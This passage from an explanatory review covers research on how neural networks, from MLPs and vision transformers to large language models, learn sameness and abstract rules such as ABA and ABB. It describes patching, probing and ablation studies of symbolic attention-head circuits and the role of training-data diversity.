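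An MLP that receives each symbol as a separate input fails on these tasks however much data it is trained on. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove this using a symmetry. Such a network has one input for "C in first place" and another for "C in second place", and nothing connects the two. If we swap C and D in second place only, the training data stay the same, because they contain neither symbol, but the test string CC becomes CD. Since training treats all inputs alike, it can't make the network's answers to CC and CD differ systematically. A transformer avoids this problem by using the same vector for C in both places.

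Even transformers needed a surprising amount of data for such simple tasks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cut this amount about tenfold on several tasks by adding one trainable number $a$ to each head, which replaces $M$ with $M + aI$ and makes the equality test easier to learn. GPT-2 also learned to distinguish ABA from ABB better when it started from weights pretrained on text than from random weights. Some of its pretrained heads have matrices with strong diagonals, which partly resemble the identity. These heads could explain the advantage, but the researchers didn't test this by disabling them.

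Completing "paper since" requires more than a label, because the model must output "paper" itself. Here the theory is less favourable. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which a network trains on A → A and B → B and must then produce D from D. Early in training, a head's output matrix learns approximately

$$W_O W_V \approx e_A e_A^{\top} + e_B e_B^{\top}$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the tokens' vectors. Each term responds to its own token. In a high-dimensional space, the vector for D is nearly orthogonal to both, so the output for D is close to zero. The proof covers only the start of training in an attention-only network with very long vectors, but in experiments too, copying got worse as the vectors got longer. The remedy is to add another trainable multiple of the identity, $bI$, to the output matrix, so that the head can pass on whatever it attends to. With both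 additions, a version of GPT-2 trained from scratch on Wikipedia text also predicted that text slightly better. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger of two datasets, at a cost of 288 extra parameters in a model with 117 million.

This kind of novelty is more demanding than the one in the ABA prompt, where only the combination of "paper" and "since" is new. Both words appeared many times in Llama's training data, so it had many chances to learn to copy them. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could copy a token it had never trained on.

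### Equality from ordinary vectors

The negative result for MLPs depends on giving every symbol its own input. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) argues that this choice explains much of the older debate about whether networks need built-in symbols. A new symbol's input is always zero during training, so the weights from it never change and the network's response to that symbol is arbitrary. Geiger and colleagues instead represented each item by a list of random numbers, so every item used every input.

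A small MLP can then compare any two items. For items $a$ and $b$ with two numbers each, four hidden units compute $a_1 - b_1$, $b_1 - a_1$, $a_2 - b_2$ and $b_2 - a_2$, and set negative results to zero. Their sum is

$$|a_1 - b_1| + |a_2 - b_2|$$

If both items are (0.3, 0.8), the absolute differences between their coordinates sum to 0. If the second item is (0.5, 0.1) instead, they sum to 0.9. The same weights compute this sum for items the network has never seen.

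To find out whether training leads to a general solution like this, Geiger and colleagues tested MLPs on entirely new vectors. With the best settings, accuracy was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 training examples. Some networks received vectors pretrained to encode up to ten yes-or-no properties, like "is blue" or "has four sides". These networks learned equality faster, but networks given random vectors also learned it.

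Geiger and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, on ABA sequences. Like the infants in Marcus and colleagues' experiments, it was given only correct sequences, and it learned to complete the pattern with new items. The researchers made this possible by having it predict a vector and taking the item with the nearest vector as its answer. Pretrained vectors didn't help, and the network needed tens of thousands of training examples, including repetitions, while the infants needed about two minutes of speech.

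A harder task asks whether two pairs show the same relation, so that AA matches BB, and AB matches CD. An MLP trained directly on this task needed more than 20,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues used a network that had already learned simple equality three times, once for each pair and once to compare the two results. It performed above chance with no further training and almost perfectly within 2,000 examples. This shows that a learned equality test is reusable, but because the researchers arranged the steps by hand, it doesn't show that a network would discover how to reuse it.

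Success also depends on how much a network's internal representations change in training. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, compared MLPs in which they change substantially ("rich" learning) with MLPs in which they hardly change ("lazy" learning). Rich networks develop hidden units whose weights for the two items are exact opposites, $v$ and $-v$. Such a unit computes

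$$v \cdot a - v \cdot b = v \cdot (a - b)$$

which is zero whenever the items match, much as in the hand-built solution above. From an approximate theory, Tong and Pehlevan predict an accuracy on new symbols of about 91% after training on pairs made from only three symbols, and 97% after five, whatever the length of the vectors. Their simulations agree closely. Lazy networks can also learn the task, but the number of symbols they need may grow with the square of the vector length. The same training data can therefore lead one network to a general comparison and leave another dependent on seeing far more symbols.

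### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Convolutional networks, which detect local visual patterns and combine them layer by layer, were long known to struggle with recognising sameness in images. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) notes that they could learn to classify pairs of abstract shapes as same or different. But in 2022, Puebla and Bowers found that their accuracy dropped sharply on images that looked different from the training images, even though the relation was unchanged. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) argues that these networks can acquire the relation through meta-learning, in which a network practises learning many related tasks, so the architecture itself isn't the obstacle.

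Pretraining turned out to make a large difference. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image much like tokens. Starting from random weights, neither did better than chance on new squiggles. After CLIP pretraining, in which a model learns to match 400 million images with their captions, both were nearly perfect on new objects of the type they had trained on. For the vision transformer, generalisation to other types depended heavily on the training images:

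| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

These are medians of five runs, and one of the squiggle runs generalised much less well. Colour and texture probably explain much of the pattern, because they are easier to compare than shape. After training on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer classified 89% of pairs as "same" when their colour and texture matched but their shapes differed. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so the model has to use shape. The CLIP transformers also reached 80 to 90% accuracy on realistic scenes in which two copies of an object differed in rotation and lighting, so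 they weren't just matching identical pixels.

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) then examined the internal workings of such a transformer. Each input image contained two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. In the early layers, patches attended mainly to other patches of the same object, and this within-object attention peaked at layer 3. Attention between the objects peaked at layer 6. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages.

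In the perceptual stage, the model represents colour and shape separately. The researchers found the part of the activation that encodes colour and replaced it with the same part from another image. Giving a blue square the colour of a red one, for example, should make the model judge it the same as a red square. The swap changed the model's judgement as intended in early layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 on, presumably because the comparison no longer depended on those activations.

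They next tested whether the comparison works for colours and shapes that don't exist. They inserted the same invented vector into both objects of a "different" pair, or two different invented vectors into a "same" pair, and checked whether the answer changed. The intervention worked best when the invented vectors were sums of real ones, and less well when they were blends. It rarely worked with vectors whose individual numbers merely followed a realistic distribution, and never with completely random vectors. The comparison evidently works beyond a memorised list of objects, but not for arbitrary content. This fits the idea of a matrix that acts like the identity only in directions the model uses. Completely random vectors might also fail because they disrupt the later layers in ways unrelated to the comparison.

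The best evidence for an abstract representation of sameness comes from the task with two pairs, where the model must judge each pair before comparing the judgments. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read these intermediate judgments and used its directions for "same" and "different" to change them. At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to the representations of two identical objects made the model treat them as different, whatever they looked like. Adding "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect. In deeper layers, the probe could still read the judgment, but adding the direction no longer reliably changed the answer. The results were similar for DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without captions, but not for the other pretrained models.

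Both stages seem necessary for the harder task. A transformer trained from scratch scored 76.5% on single pairs and 50.1% on two pairs, where chance is 50%. The researchers then added two training objectives. One rewarded separate representations of colour and shape, and the other rewarded attention that moved from within objects to between them. Either objective raised accuracy on single pairs to about 94%. On two pairs, neither helped much alone, but together they raised accuracy to 94.1%. The model trained with both scored only 77.4% on new combinations of familiar shapes and colours, so it had not learned a fully general rule.

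### Choosing between the same objects and the same pattern

Lepori and colleagues trained their models on thousands of labelled images. *Matching Object or Relation?* tests whether current vision-language models use sameness after just two examples in the prompt. Both example images have the same made-up name, such as "XXX", and show three objects in the same pattern, for example small-large-small (ABA). The model must decide which of two other images is also an "XXX". One has new objects in the same pattern, and the other reuses the original objects in a different pattern.

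When answering directly, GPT-5.4-mini chose the matching pattern 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so a low score may reflect a preference for matching objects rather than an inability to see the pattern. Indeed, when asked to reason step by step, GPT-5.4-mini chose the matching pattern 83% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 always did.

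Smaller models chose the matching pattern less often when the objects' colours and sizes were varied slightly at random, even though red objects still looked red and small ones still looked small. The rate fell from about 75% to 50% for the smaller of two Gemma 4 models and from 100% to 92% for the larger one. A comparison based on similarity could produce this drop, but the cause is unknown. The models may compare the objects' exact appearance, or they may become less certain which objects count as red or small.

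Model size also affects the order of processing. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the internal similarities between images depended more on the objects than on the pattern at every layer. The pattern became more important than the objects about 45% of the way through the 4-billion-parameter model and about 30% of the way through the 9-billion-parameter model.

The evidence about individual heads is harder to interpret. In Gemma-4-26B, patching located the strongest head for matching patterns in layer 28 and the strongest for matching objects in layer 12. But the two patched prompts differed in whether the image with the matching pattern was labelled A or B, so a head that only passes on the chosen letter could have the same effect as one that compares patterns. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because disabling the three strongest heads for matching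 patterns also reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by more than disabling three random heads did. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles about coloured grids, and its answers consist of grid cells rather than a choice between A and B.

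## The three-stage symbolic circuit for abstract rules

To complete "iron seven iron, cloud left cloud, paper since", the model has to detect sameness, work out which earlier item in each group the third one repeats, carry that information to the end of the prompt, and use it to pick a word from the last group. Yang and colleagues propose that large language models do this with three types of attention head, and they tested the proposal mainly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 5,120 heads.

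Their prompts had a separator between items, so the model makes its prediction at the separator after "since". The proposed circuit works as follows:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third item of each example. At the second "iron", they compare the word with the two before it and find a match in first place. They write the place of the match to the residual stream, which amounts to giving the word the role A. In "iron seven seven", the match would be in second place and the role would be B.
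2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the final separator. They attend to the third items of the two examples, where the role is A both times, and write A as the predicted role of the next item.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, also act at the final separator. They use the predicted role as a query, attend to the word that has this role in the last group, and copy "paper".

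The third step needs a link between role A and "paper". The link could come from "paper" being the first item, but not from a comparison, since "paper" doesn't match anything in its group yet. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a representation of the role at the word's position, a form of variable binding, but they did not test this directly.

### The Abstractor

The first stage needs heads that compare words without copying them. Yang and colleagues took this idea from the Abstractor, a modified transformer module that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, designed for learning relations. If the rows of $X$ are the vectors of the input items, ordinary self-attention computes

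$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi_q(X)\,\phi_k(X)^{\top}\big)\,\phi_v(X)$$

where $\phi_q$, $\phi_k$ and $\phi_v$ produce the queries, keys and values. Relational cross-attention replaces the values:

$$\sigma\big(\phi_q(X)\,\phi_k(X)^{\top}\big)\,S$$

Here $\sigma$ is a softmax or a similar function, and the rows of $S$ are vectors that identify the items without describing them. Altabaa and colleagues call these vectors symbols, in the same sense that $x$ is a symbol in $y = x^2$. In the simplest version, each symbol stands for a position in the sequence.

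Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ stand for first and second place in a group, and at the third item of "iron seven iron", 90% of the attention goes to the first item and 10% to the second. The output is $0.9\,s_1 + 0.1\,s_2$. For "cloud left cloud", the same attention weights give the same output. For "iron seven seven", the output is $0.1\,s_1 + 0.9\,s_2$. An ordinary head would give $0.9\,v_{\text{iron}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{seven}}$ for "iron seven iron" and a different output for "cloud left cloud".

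The same operation can compute relations other than sameness. Altabaa and colleagues put 64 random vectors in a fixed order and trained networks to judge which of two came first. The Abstractor learned to judge pairs it had not seen, while an MLP did not learn the task. The Abstractor also needed much less data than a standard transformer on tasks such as sorting. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) contrasts this design with standard attention, which passes information about the items themselves to later processing.

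Yang and colleagues hypothesise that some of Llama's heads learned to work this way during training, though the model's design doesn't require it. The values in these heads would encode an item's place in its group instead of the word itself, so ordinary attention would do the same calculation as the Abstractor. Such a head would also have to ignore the current word, even though that word is visible to it and matches itself perfectly.

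### Changing the role or changing the word

To find heads of each type, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts that differ either in the rule or in the answer. With the words from the running example, the prompts are:

| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| iron seven iron, cloud left cloud, paper since | ABA | paper |
| seven iron iron, left cloud cloud, since paper | ABB | paper |
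| iron seven iron, cloud left cloud, since paper | ABA | since |

The first design changes the role and keeps the word fixed. The researchers patch a head's output from the second prompt into the first. Both prompts have the correct answer "paper" and the same third items, "iron" and "cloud". These words repeat the first item of their groups in the first prompt and the second item in the second prompt. If the patched output carries the role, the model should now apply ABB to "paper since" and answer "since". An output that carried only the word "paper" could not have this effect.

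The second design changes the word and keeps the role fixed. The researchers patch from the third prompt into the first. Both prompts follow the ABA rule, so patching a head that carries only the role should make no difference, whereas patching a head that carries the answer word should change the answer from "paper" to "since".

The score for both designs is the change in the difference between two logits. If $\ell$ is a word's logit in the original run and $\ell^*$ its logit after patching, then

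$$s = \big[\ell^*(\text{since}) - \ell^*(\text{paper})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{since}) - \ell(\text{paper})\big]$$

For example, suppose "paper" has a logit of 14 and "since" a logit of 10, a difference of −4. If patching changes them to 13.4 and 10.2, the difference becomes −3.2 and the score is 0.8.

Yang and colleagues first patched the combined output of each layer's attention heads and MLP, one position at a time. Changing the role had an effect in early layers at the third item of each example and in middle layers at the final separator. Changing the word had an effect in later layers at the final separator. These positions and their order match the proposal's predictions.

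They then patched single heads at these positions, using 100 prompts for each direction of patching, and kept only heads whose scores passed a permutation test. If no head had a real effect, the chance of any passing would be below 5%. A small share of the heads passed, and few belonged to more than one of the three types. The strongest symbol abstraction heads scored only about 0.5 and the strongest heads of the other types about 1, so each stage probably depends on several heads.

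### What the heads attend to and represent

The heads' attention largely followed the predictions. From the third item of an example, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. This pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first. From the final separator, symbolic induction heads attended to the third items of the examples, while retrieval heads attended to the last group, specifically to "paper" under ABA and "since" under ABB.

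Yang and colleagues also used RSA to check what the heads' vectors encode. They arranged each of 40 sets of words into four prompts, so that words and roles varied separately. They correlated the similarities between a head's vectors with one prediction based on roles and another based on words.

| Heads | Vector | Correlation with roles | Correlation with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Query | 0.30 | 0.41 |
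| | Key | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| | Value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | Output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Value | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| | Output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Query | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| | Key | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| | Value | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| | Output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Overall, the table fits the proposal. The queries of symbol abstraction heads reflect words somewhat more than roles, while their outputs reflect mainly roles. Retrieval heads show the reverse pattern.

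The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit the proposed circuit less well. A head needs keys that encode words in order to compare words, but these keys matched roles much better. They come from the first two items of a group, where the item with role A always comes first, so they may mainly encode the item's position. The weaker word information might still be enough for the comparison, but RSA can't show whether it is.

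The table leaves out the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads because Yang and colleagues needed other rules to study them. An ordinary induction head matches on the previous token, so a symbolic one might match on the previous role, or it might match on an item's place in its group. Yang and colleagues couldn't tell these possibilities apart with ABA and ABB, so they used the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. For instance, the fourth item of AABA and the third item of ABCB both follow a B, so their keys should be similar if the heads match on the previous role. Correlations were higher for place (0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys) than for the previous role (0.33 and 0.29). Despite their name, symbolic induction heads therefore seem to look up which role filled the same place in earlier groups, instead of predicting each role from the one before it.

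The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were also somewhat more similar when two prompts shared a word, so they encode more than roles. To check for a signal shared across words, Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to tell ABA from ABB and tested them on prompts with entirely different words. The probes were 98.6% accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% accurate for symbolic induction heads. Part of each output evidently indicates the rule in the same way whatever the words are, although a probe can't show that later heads use only that part.

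When the model answered wrongly, the correlation with roles fell from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads and from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads. The larger drop for symbolic induction heads suggests that errors arise more often when the model combines the roles from the examples than when it assigns them, though a difference between correlations is only rough evidence.

Finally, Yang and colleagues ablated the heads of each type in order of their scores, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the model's heads to get the same drop. The circuit's heads are therefore necessary for this task, but the ablations don't show that they are specific to abstract rules, because the researchers measured only this task.

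### How the circuit relates to induction heads and function vectors

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that ordinary induction heads also match patterns approximately, so symbolic induction heads might just be induction heads under another name. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing scores across all the heads in the model. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with prefix-matching scores, which measure literal induction. With the average indirect effect, which identifies function-vector heads, the correlation was 0.82. (An extended version of the study gives 0.11 and 0.86.)

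Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads. When they computed function-vector scores at the third item of each example instead of the end of the prompt, the scores correlated with symbol abstraction scores at 0.47 and with symbolic induction scores at only 0.06. This suggests that symbol abstraction heads first extract the relation within each example, and symbolic induction heads then combine the results into a function vector at the end of the prompt. This account fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of single-example vectors.

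Yang and colleagues computed the function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so the correlation of 0.82 doesn't show that the same heads also convey relations such as "antonym". The two scores also come from similar experiments, in which researchers patch a head at the end of the prompt and measure how the answer changes. Retrieval heads act at that position too, but the averaging in a function-vector score should remove most of the information they carry about any one word.

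Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the link causally in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Wessel made a function vector for each rule from prompts with ten examples, then added it to prompts with no examples, such as "paper since" alone. The table shows how often the model followed the rule:

| | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Vector added | 86% | 89% |
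| Vector added, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

The function vector can evidently replace the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and largely for ABA, but the model still needs retrieval heads to turn the role into a word. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below 1%. But Wessel had to multiply the function vector by 25, and without that scaling it raised ABA accuracy only to 2%. Wessel also built the vector from 29 heads, only seven of which were symbolic induction heads, so it isn't purely the output of the second stage.

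### How examples strengthen the circuit

Yang and colleagues' main results come from a model that is 95% accurate with two examples. Smaller models need more examples, which allowed Wessel to study the circuit when it works poorly. Gemma gets only 17% of ABA prompts right with one example and 99% with ten. Yet patching identified much the same leading heads in both cases, and their scores increased up to eightfold with more examples. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, but in Qwen 3 4B the ranking of the heads changed more.

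When Wessel patched the outputs of all three types of head from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Prompts with no examples contain no third items for symbol abstraction heads to act on, but patching the other two types of head still raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Wessel concludes that examples mainly strengthen the signal in a circuit that the model already has.

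The 56% probably overstates how much the rule alone contributes, because the ten-example prompts ended with the same two words as the prompts being patched, so the retrieval heads' outputs could carry the answer itself. Patching only the retrieval heads gave 18%. Patching only the symbolic induction heads gave 31%, and 23% when their outputs came from prompts with entirely different words. The 23% is the cleanest evidence that the model can apply a rule supplied from outside, and it is far above the 1% without patching.

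### Thirteen models and two harder tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments in 12 more models, for a total of 13 from four families (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2). With ten examples, all nine models outside the GPT-2 family solved ABA and ABB almost perfectly. All nine had significant heads of each type, in the expected order.

The four GPT-2 models performed poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. This supports a link between the circuit and success, but GPT-2 models are smaller and trained on less text than the others, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Size may not be essential, since *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found heads with the same signatures in a model trained from scratch on such rules.

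The GPT-2 results are also puzzling for the proposal, because the models had significant symbolic induction heads even where the researchers found no symbol abstraction heads to supply the roles. Either GPT-2 computes the roles in a way that patching didn't detect, or a high symbolic induction score doesn't require the full circuit.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on letter-string analogies. The successor rule moves the last letter one step forward in the alphabet (ijk → ijl), and the predecessor rule moves the first letter one step back (jkl → ikl). With two examples, the model got all three letters right 99.2% of the time for successors and 82.0% for predecessors. The researchers again found early, middle and late heads with the expected effects.

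Retrieval alone can't complete this task, because the next letter may not appear in the prompt. To continue wxy, for example, the model has to produce z. The MLP layers' effects were concentrated after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves y and then finds the letter that follows it. This second step requires knowledge of the alphabet, which no part of the ABA circuit needs.

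The verbal analogies used antonyms and synonyms. "Rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :" and "impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy :" both lead to "idle", so the researchers could change the relation while keeping the answer the same. The model preferred the right word to the one that the other relation would give 88.4% of the time for antonyms and 77.0% for synonyms, where guessing would give 50%. Heads of the three types again appeared in the expected order, but they were not consistently the same heads. The table shows how well a head's score for one relation or rule predicts its score for the other in the same task:

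| Heads | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Antonym and synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The negative correlation is hard to reconcile with a general mechanism for representing roles. If a head carried whichever relation the examples show, patching it from a synonym prompt should push the answer towards synonyms, and patching it from an antonym prompt should push the answer towards antonyms. Instead, heads that pushed towards synonyms in the first case tended to push away from antonyms in the second. Scores also correlated only weakly between tasks, at 0.08 to 0.20 for symbol abstraction heads and 0.34 to 0.42 for symbolic induction heads. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the heads are partly specialised. The three tasks seem to share an order of processing more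 than they share a single circuit.

Wessel found a similar division in Gemma. Identity rules and letter strings had the same strongest symbolic induction head and the same strongest retrieval head, but different leading symbol abstraction heads. This difference is plausible because recognising a repeated word requires a different comparison from recognising a step in the alphabet.

### How abstract are the roles?

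Wessel's experiments also tested whether the rule signal depends on the words. Wessel patched symbolic induction heads from ten-example ABA prompts into one-example ABA prompts, either with matching words or with no words in common:

| Model | No patching | Matching words | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

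With different words, patching kept about 69% of the improvement in Gemma, 52% in Qwen and all of it in Llama. Patching random heads also raised Llama's accuracy, to 66.5%, so not all of its improvement is specific to these heads. By this measure, the signal seems to be independent of the words in Llama, but part of it depends on them in Gemma and Qwen. Patching is stronger evidence than similarity alone because it tests the models' answers.

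A signal can be independent of the words and still be simpler than a variable. In every ABA and ABB prompt, A is the first item of the group and B is the second, so the heads might carry only "copy the first item" or "copy the second item". Wessel likens the task to a table with three columns and a copying operation. A copying instruction of this kind is abstract because it works for any words, but it refers to a position rather than to a role that could occur in several positions.

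Longer rules could separate role from position. In "iron iron seven iron", the first two items have the same role but different positions. If the model represents roles, its representations of these two items should share a component that doesn't depend on position, and patching that component should affect the answer. Yang and colleagues used the rule AABA, but only to study the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads, and they found that both reflect position.

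The narrow choice of rules also limits what the probes show. A probe that distinguishes ABA from ABB only has to recover one yes-or-no fact, which a model could represent without a general system for rules. None of the main experiments requires the model to combine two rules or track many roles at once.

Yang and colleagues say the model more likely implements an approximate version of the circuit than the exact one, because the role representations keep some information about the words. They suggest this might help explain why familiar content affects models' reasoning.

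The circuit is probably also incomplete. For instance, a head that marks where each group begins would do the same thing under ABA and ABB, so patching between the two rules would miss it. Patching all three types of head brought Gemma to 88% with one example, while ten real examples bring it to 99%. Wessel thinks missing components like this probably explain the difference.

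## What makes symbolic mechanisms emerge in training

Yang and colleagues found few symbol abstraction heads in GPT-2, which could be due to its design or its training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Melody Li and Taylor Webb trained a model with the design of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers and about 90 million parameters) from scratch on only ABA and ABB rules. The model developed these heads, so the design does not prevent them from forming. An even smaller network may be enough, since Al-Saeedi and Harma (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, found that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template.

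### Swapping the rule inside the model

Each of Li and Webb's prompts had one complete example followed by an unfinished one, like "iron seven iron, paper since" but with arbitrary tokens and no comma. Three heads in an early layer passed the same attention and patching tests as symbol abstraction heads in pretrained models, so they seem to signal the rule at the third item.

To measure how much a model relies on such a signal, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. This gives two role vectors for each layer $\ell$, $\hat{e}_{A,\ell}$ and $\hat{e}_{B,\ell}$. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the state $h_\ell$ at the third item, at every layer:

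$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

For ABB prompts, they did the reverse. If the swap works on the example above, the model switches from "paper" to "since". The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the model gives the exact answer the opposite rule requires. Because both averages come from the same tokens, subtracting one from the other removes most of what is specific to those tokens. A high flip rate therefore means that a signal at the third item determines which rule the model follows, and that much the same signal works for any tokens.

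### The effect of varied data

The flip rate rose with the diversity of the training data on all four measures that Li and Webb tried:

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | two: 5% | ten: 95% |
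| Share of tokens tied to one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The first row is weak evidence of which solution a model prefers, because the models trained on 200 prompts fitted those prompts but failed on new ones. A model that hasn't learned the rule has no rule signal to swap. The vocabulary had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts with four different tokens each contain at most 800 of them, so most test tokens were new to the model. With 100,000 prompts, each token appeared about 40 times on average.

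Vocabulary size is more informative, because the models with 100 tokens solved new prompts but still had a flip rate of only 5%. With a small vocabulary, the model could memorise which rule each example follows. With 50 tokens, there are only 4,900 possible examples (50 × 49 ordered pairs, each in two patterns), and each appears about 400 times in 2 million training prompts. With 500 tokens, there are 499,000 possible examples, and each appears about four times.

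The two rules were patterns of three items, ABA and ABB, while the ten rules were patterns of five, such as ABABA and ABCBB. Pattern length therefore changed along with the number of rules, which makes the effect of the number of rules less clear.

Training for longer could also raise the flip rate. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first reached 95% accuracy, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb compare this to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later finds a general solution, but here the early solution already worked on new prompts. They attribute that early solution to simple token statistics. However, a single token doesn't indicate the rule when any token can fill either role, so the model seems more likely to have used stored examples. A two-layer model with half a million parameters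 already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution.

### Reversing the roles

The last row of the table concerns role-token bias, the share of the vocabulary that fills only one role during training. Suppose "iron" and "paper" appear only as A, and "seven" and "since" only as B. A model can then solve every training prompt without comparing any words. If the third word is an A word, the model outputs the first word of the unfinished group. Otherwise, it outputs the second.

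At test time, Li and Webb reversed the roles, as in "seven iron seven, since paper". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "since". A model that uses the shortcut treats "seven" as a sign of ABB and answers "paper". Models with a 100-token vocabulary passed this test when there was no bias but failed it under full bias, even though they still solved ordinary prompts almost perfectly. Models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias.

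Failing this test is good evidence of a shortcut, but under full bias a model can pass it without having learned the rule. In the training data, the answer is always the word from the same class as the third word. This still holds after the reversal, since "seven" and "since" are both B words. A model that matched classes would get "since" right without checking whether the third word repeats the first.

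The 98% figure without bias is also puzzling, because the training curves for this experiment are for a vocabulary of 100, which gave only 5% in the vocabulary comparison. The models that reached 98% may have trained for longer or on more data.

### Altered transformers and a plain MLP

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that seem useful for symbolic computation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens:

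- One version had separate MLP weights for every position in the prompt.
- Another used the same vector as query, key and value.
- A third replaced the dot product of query and key with a small trained network.

The first two reached a flip rate of 100%, and the third about 90%. Li and Webb then trained a plain MLP with no attention, which receives all the token vectors joined into one. It reached 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Role-token bias lowered its flip rate much as it did the transformer's.

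Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main driver of symbolic mechanisms. They have good evidence that data diversity is the main factor in which networks can learn ABA and ABB, but their claim about mechanisms goes further than the evidence. The flip rate shows only that a network has a token-independent code for the rule, not how the network computes or uses that code.

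The measure is also less specific in the MLP. In a transformer, the intervention changes only the third item. The MLP has no separate state for each item, so Li and Webb add the difference to its entire hidden state at every layer. By the later layers, this difference could encode only whether to copy the fourth or the fifth token, without representing a role. They acknowledge that how an MLP implements the rule remains open.

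A low flip rate is also ambiguous. A transformer might have learned the rule but compare the words of the example at a later position, in which case changing the third item would have little effect. The reversed-role test helps because it doesn't depend on where the model does the computation.

### A rotation in place of two stages

Even the transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Li and Webb propose that they instead use a rotation at the final position. The early layers store the two words of the unfinished group in separate parts of the residual stream, one for each role. Later layers then rotate this arrangement according to the rule, so that the right word ends up in the part the model reads its output from.

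In a simplified version with one number for each word, $a$ for "paper" and $b$ for "since", suppose the model reads its answer from the second place. Under ABB, it leaves the state alone and reads $b$. Under ABA, it applies a quarter turn:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -b \\ a \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the second place holds $a$, so the model answers "paper".

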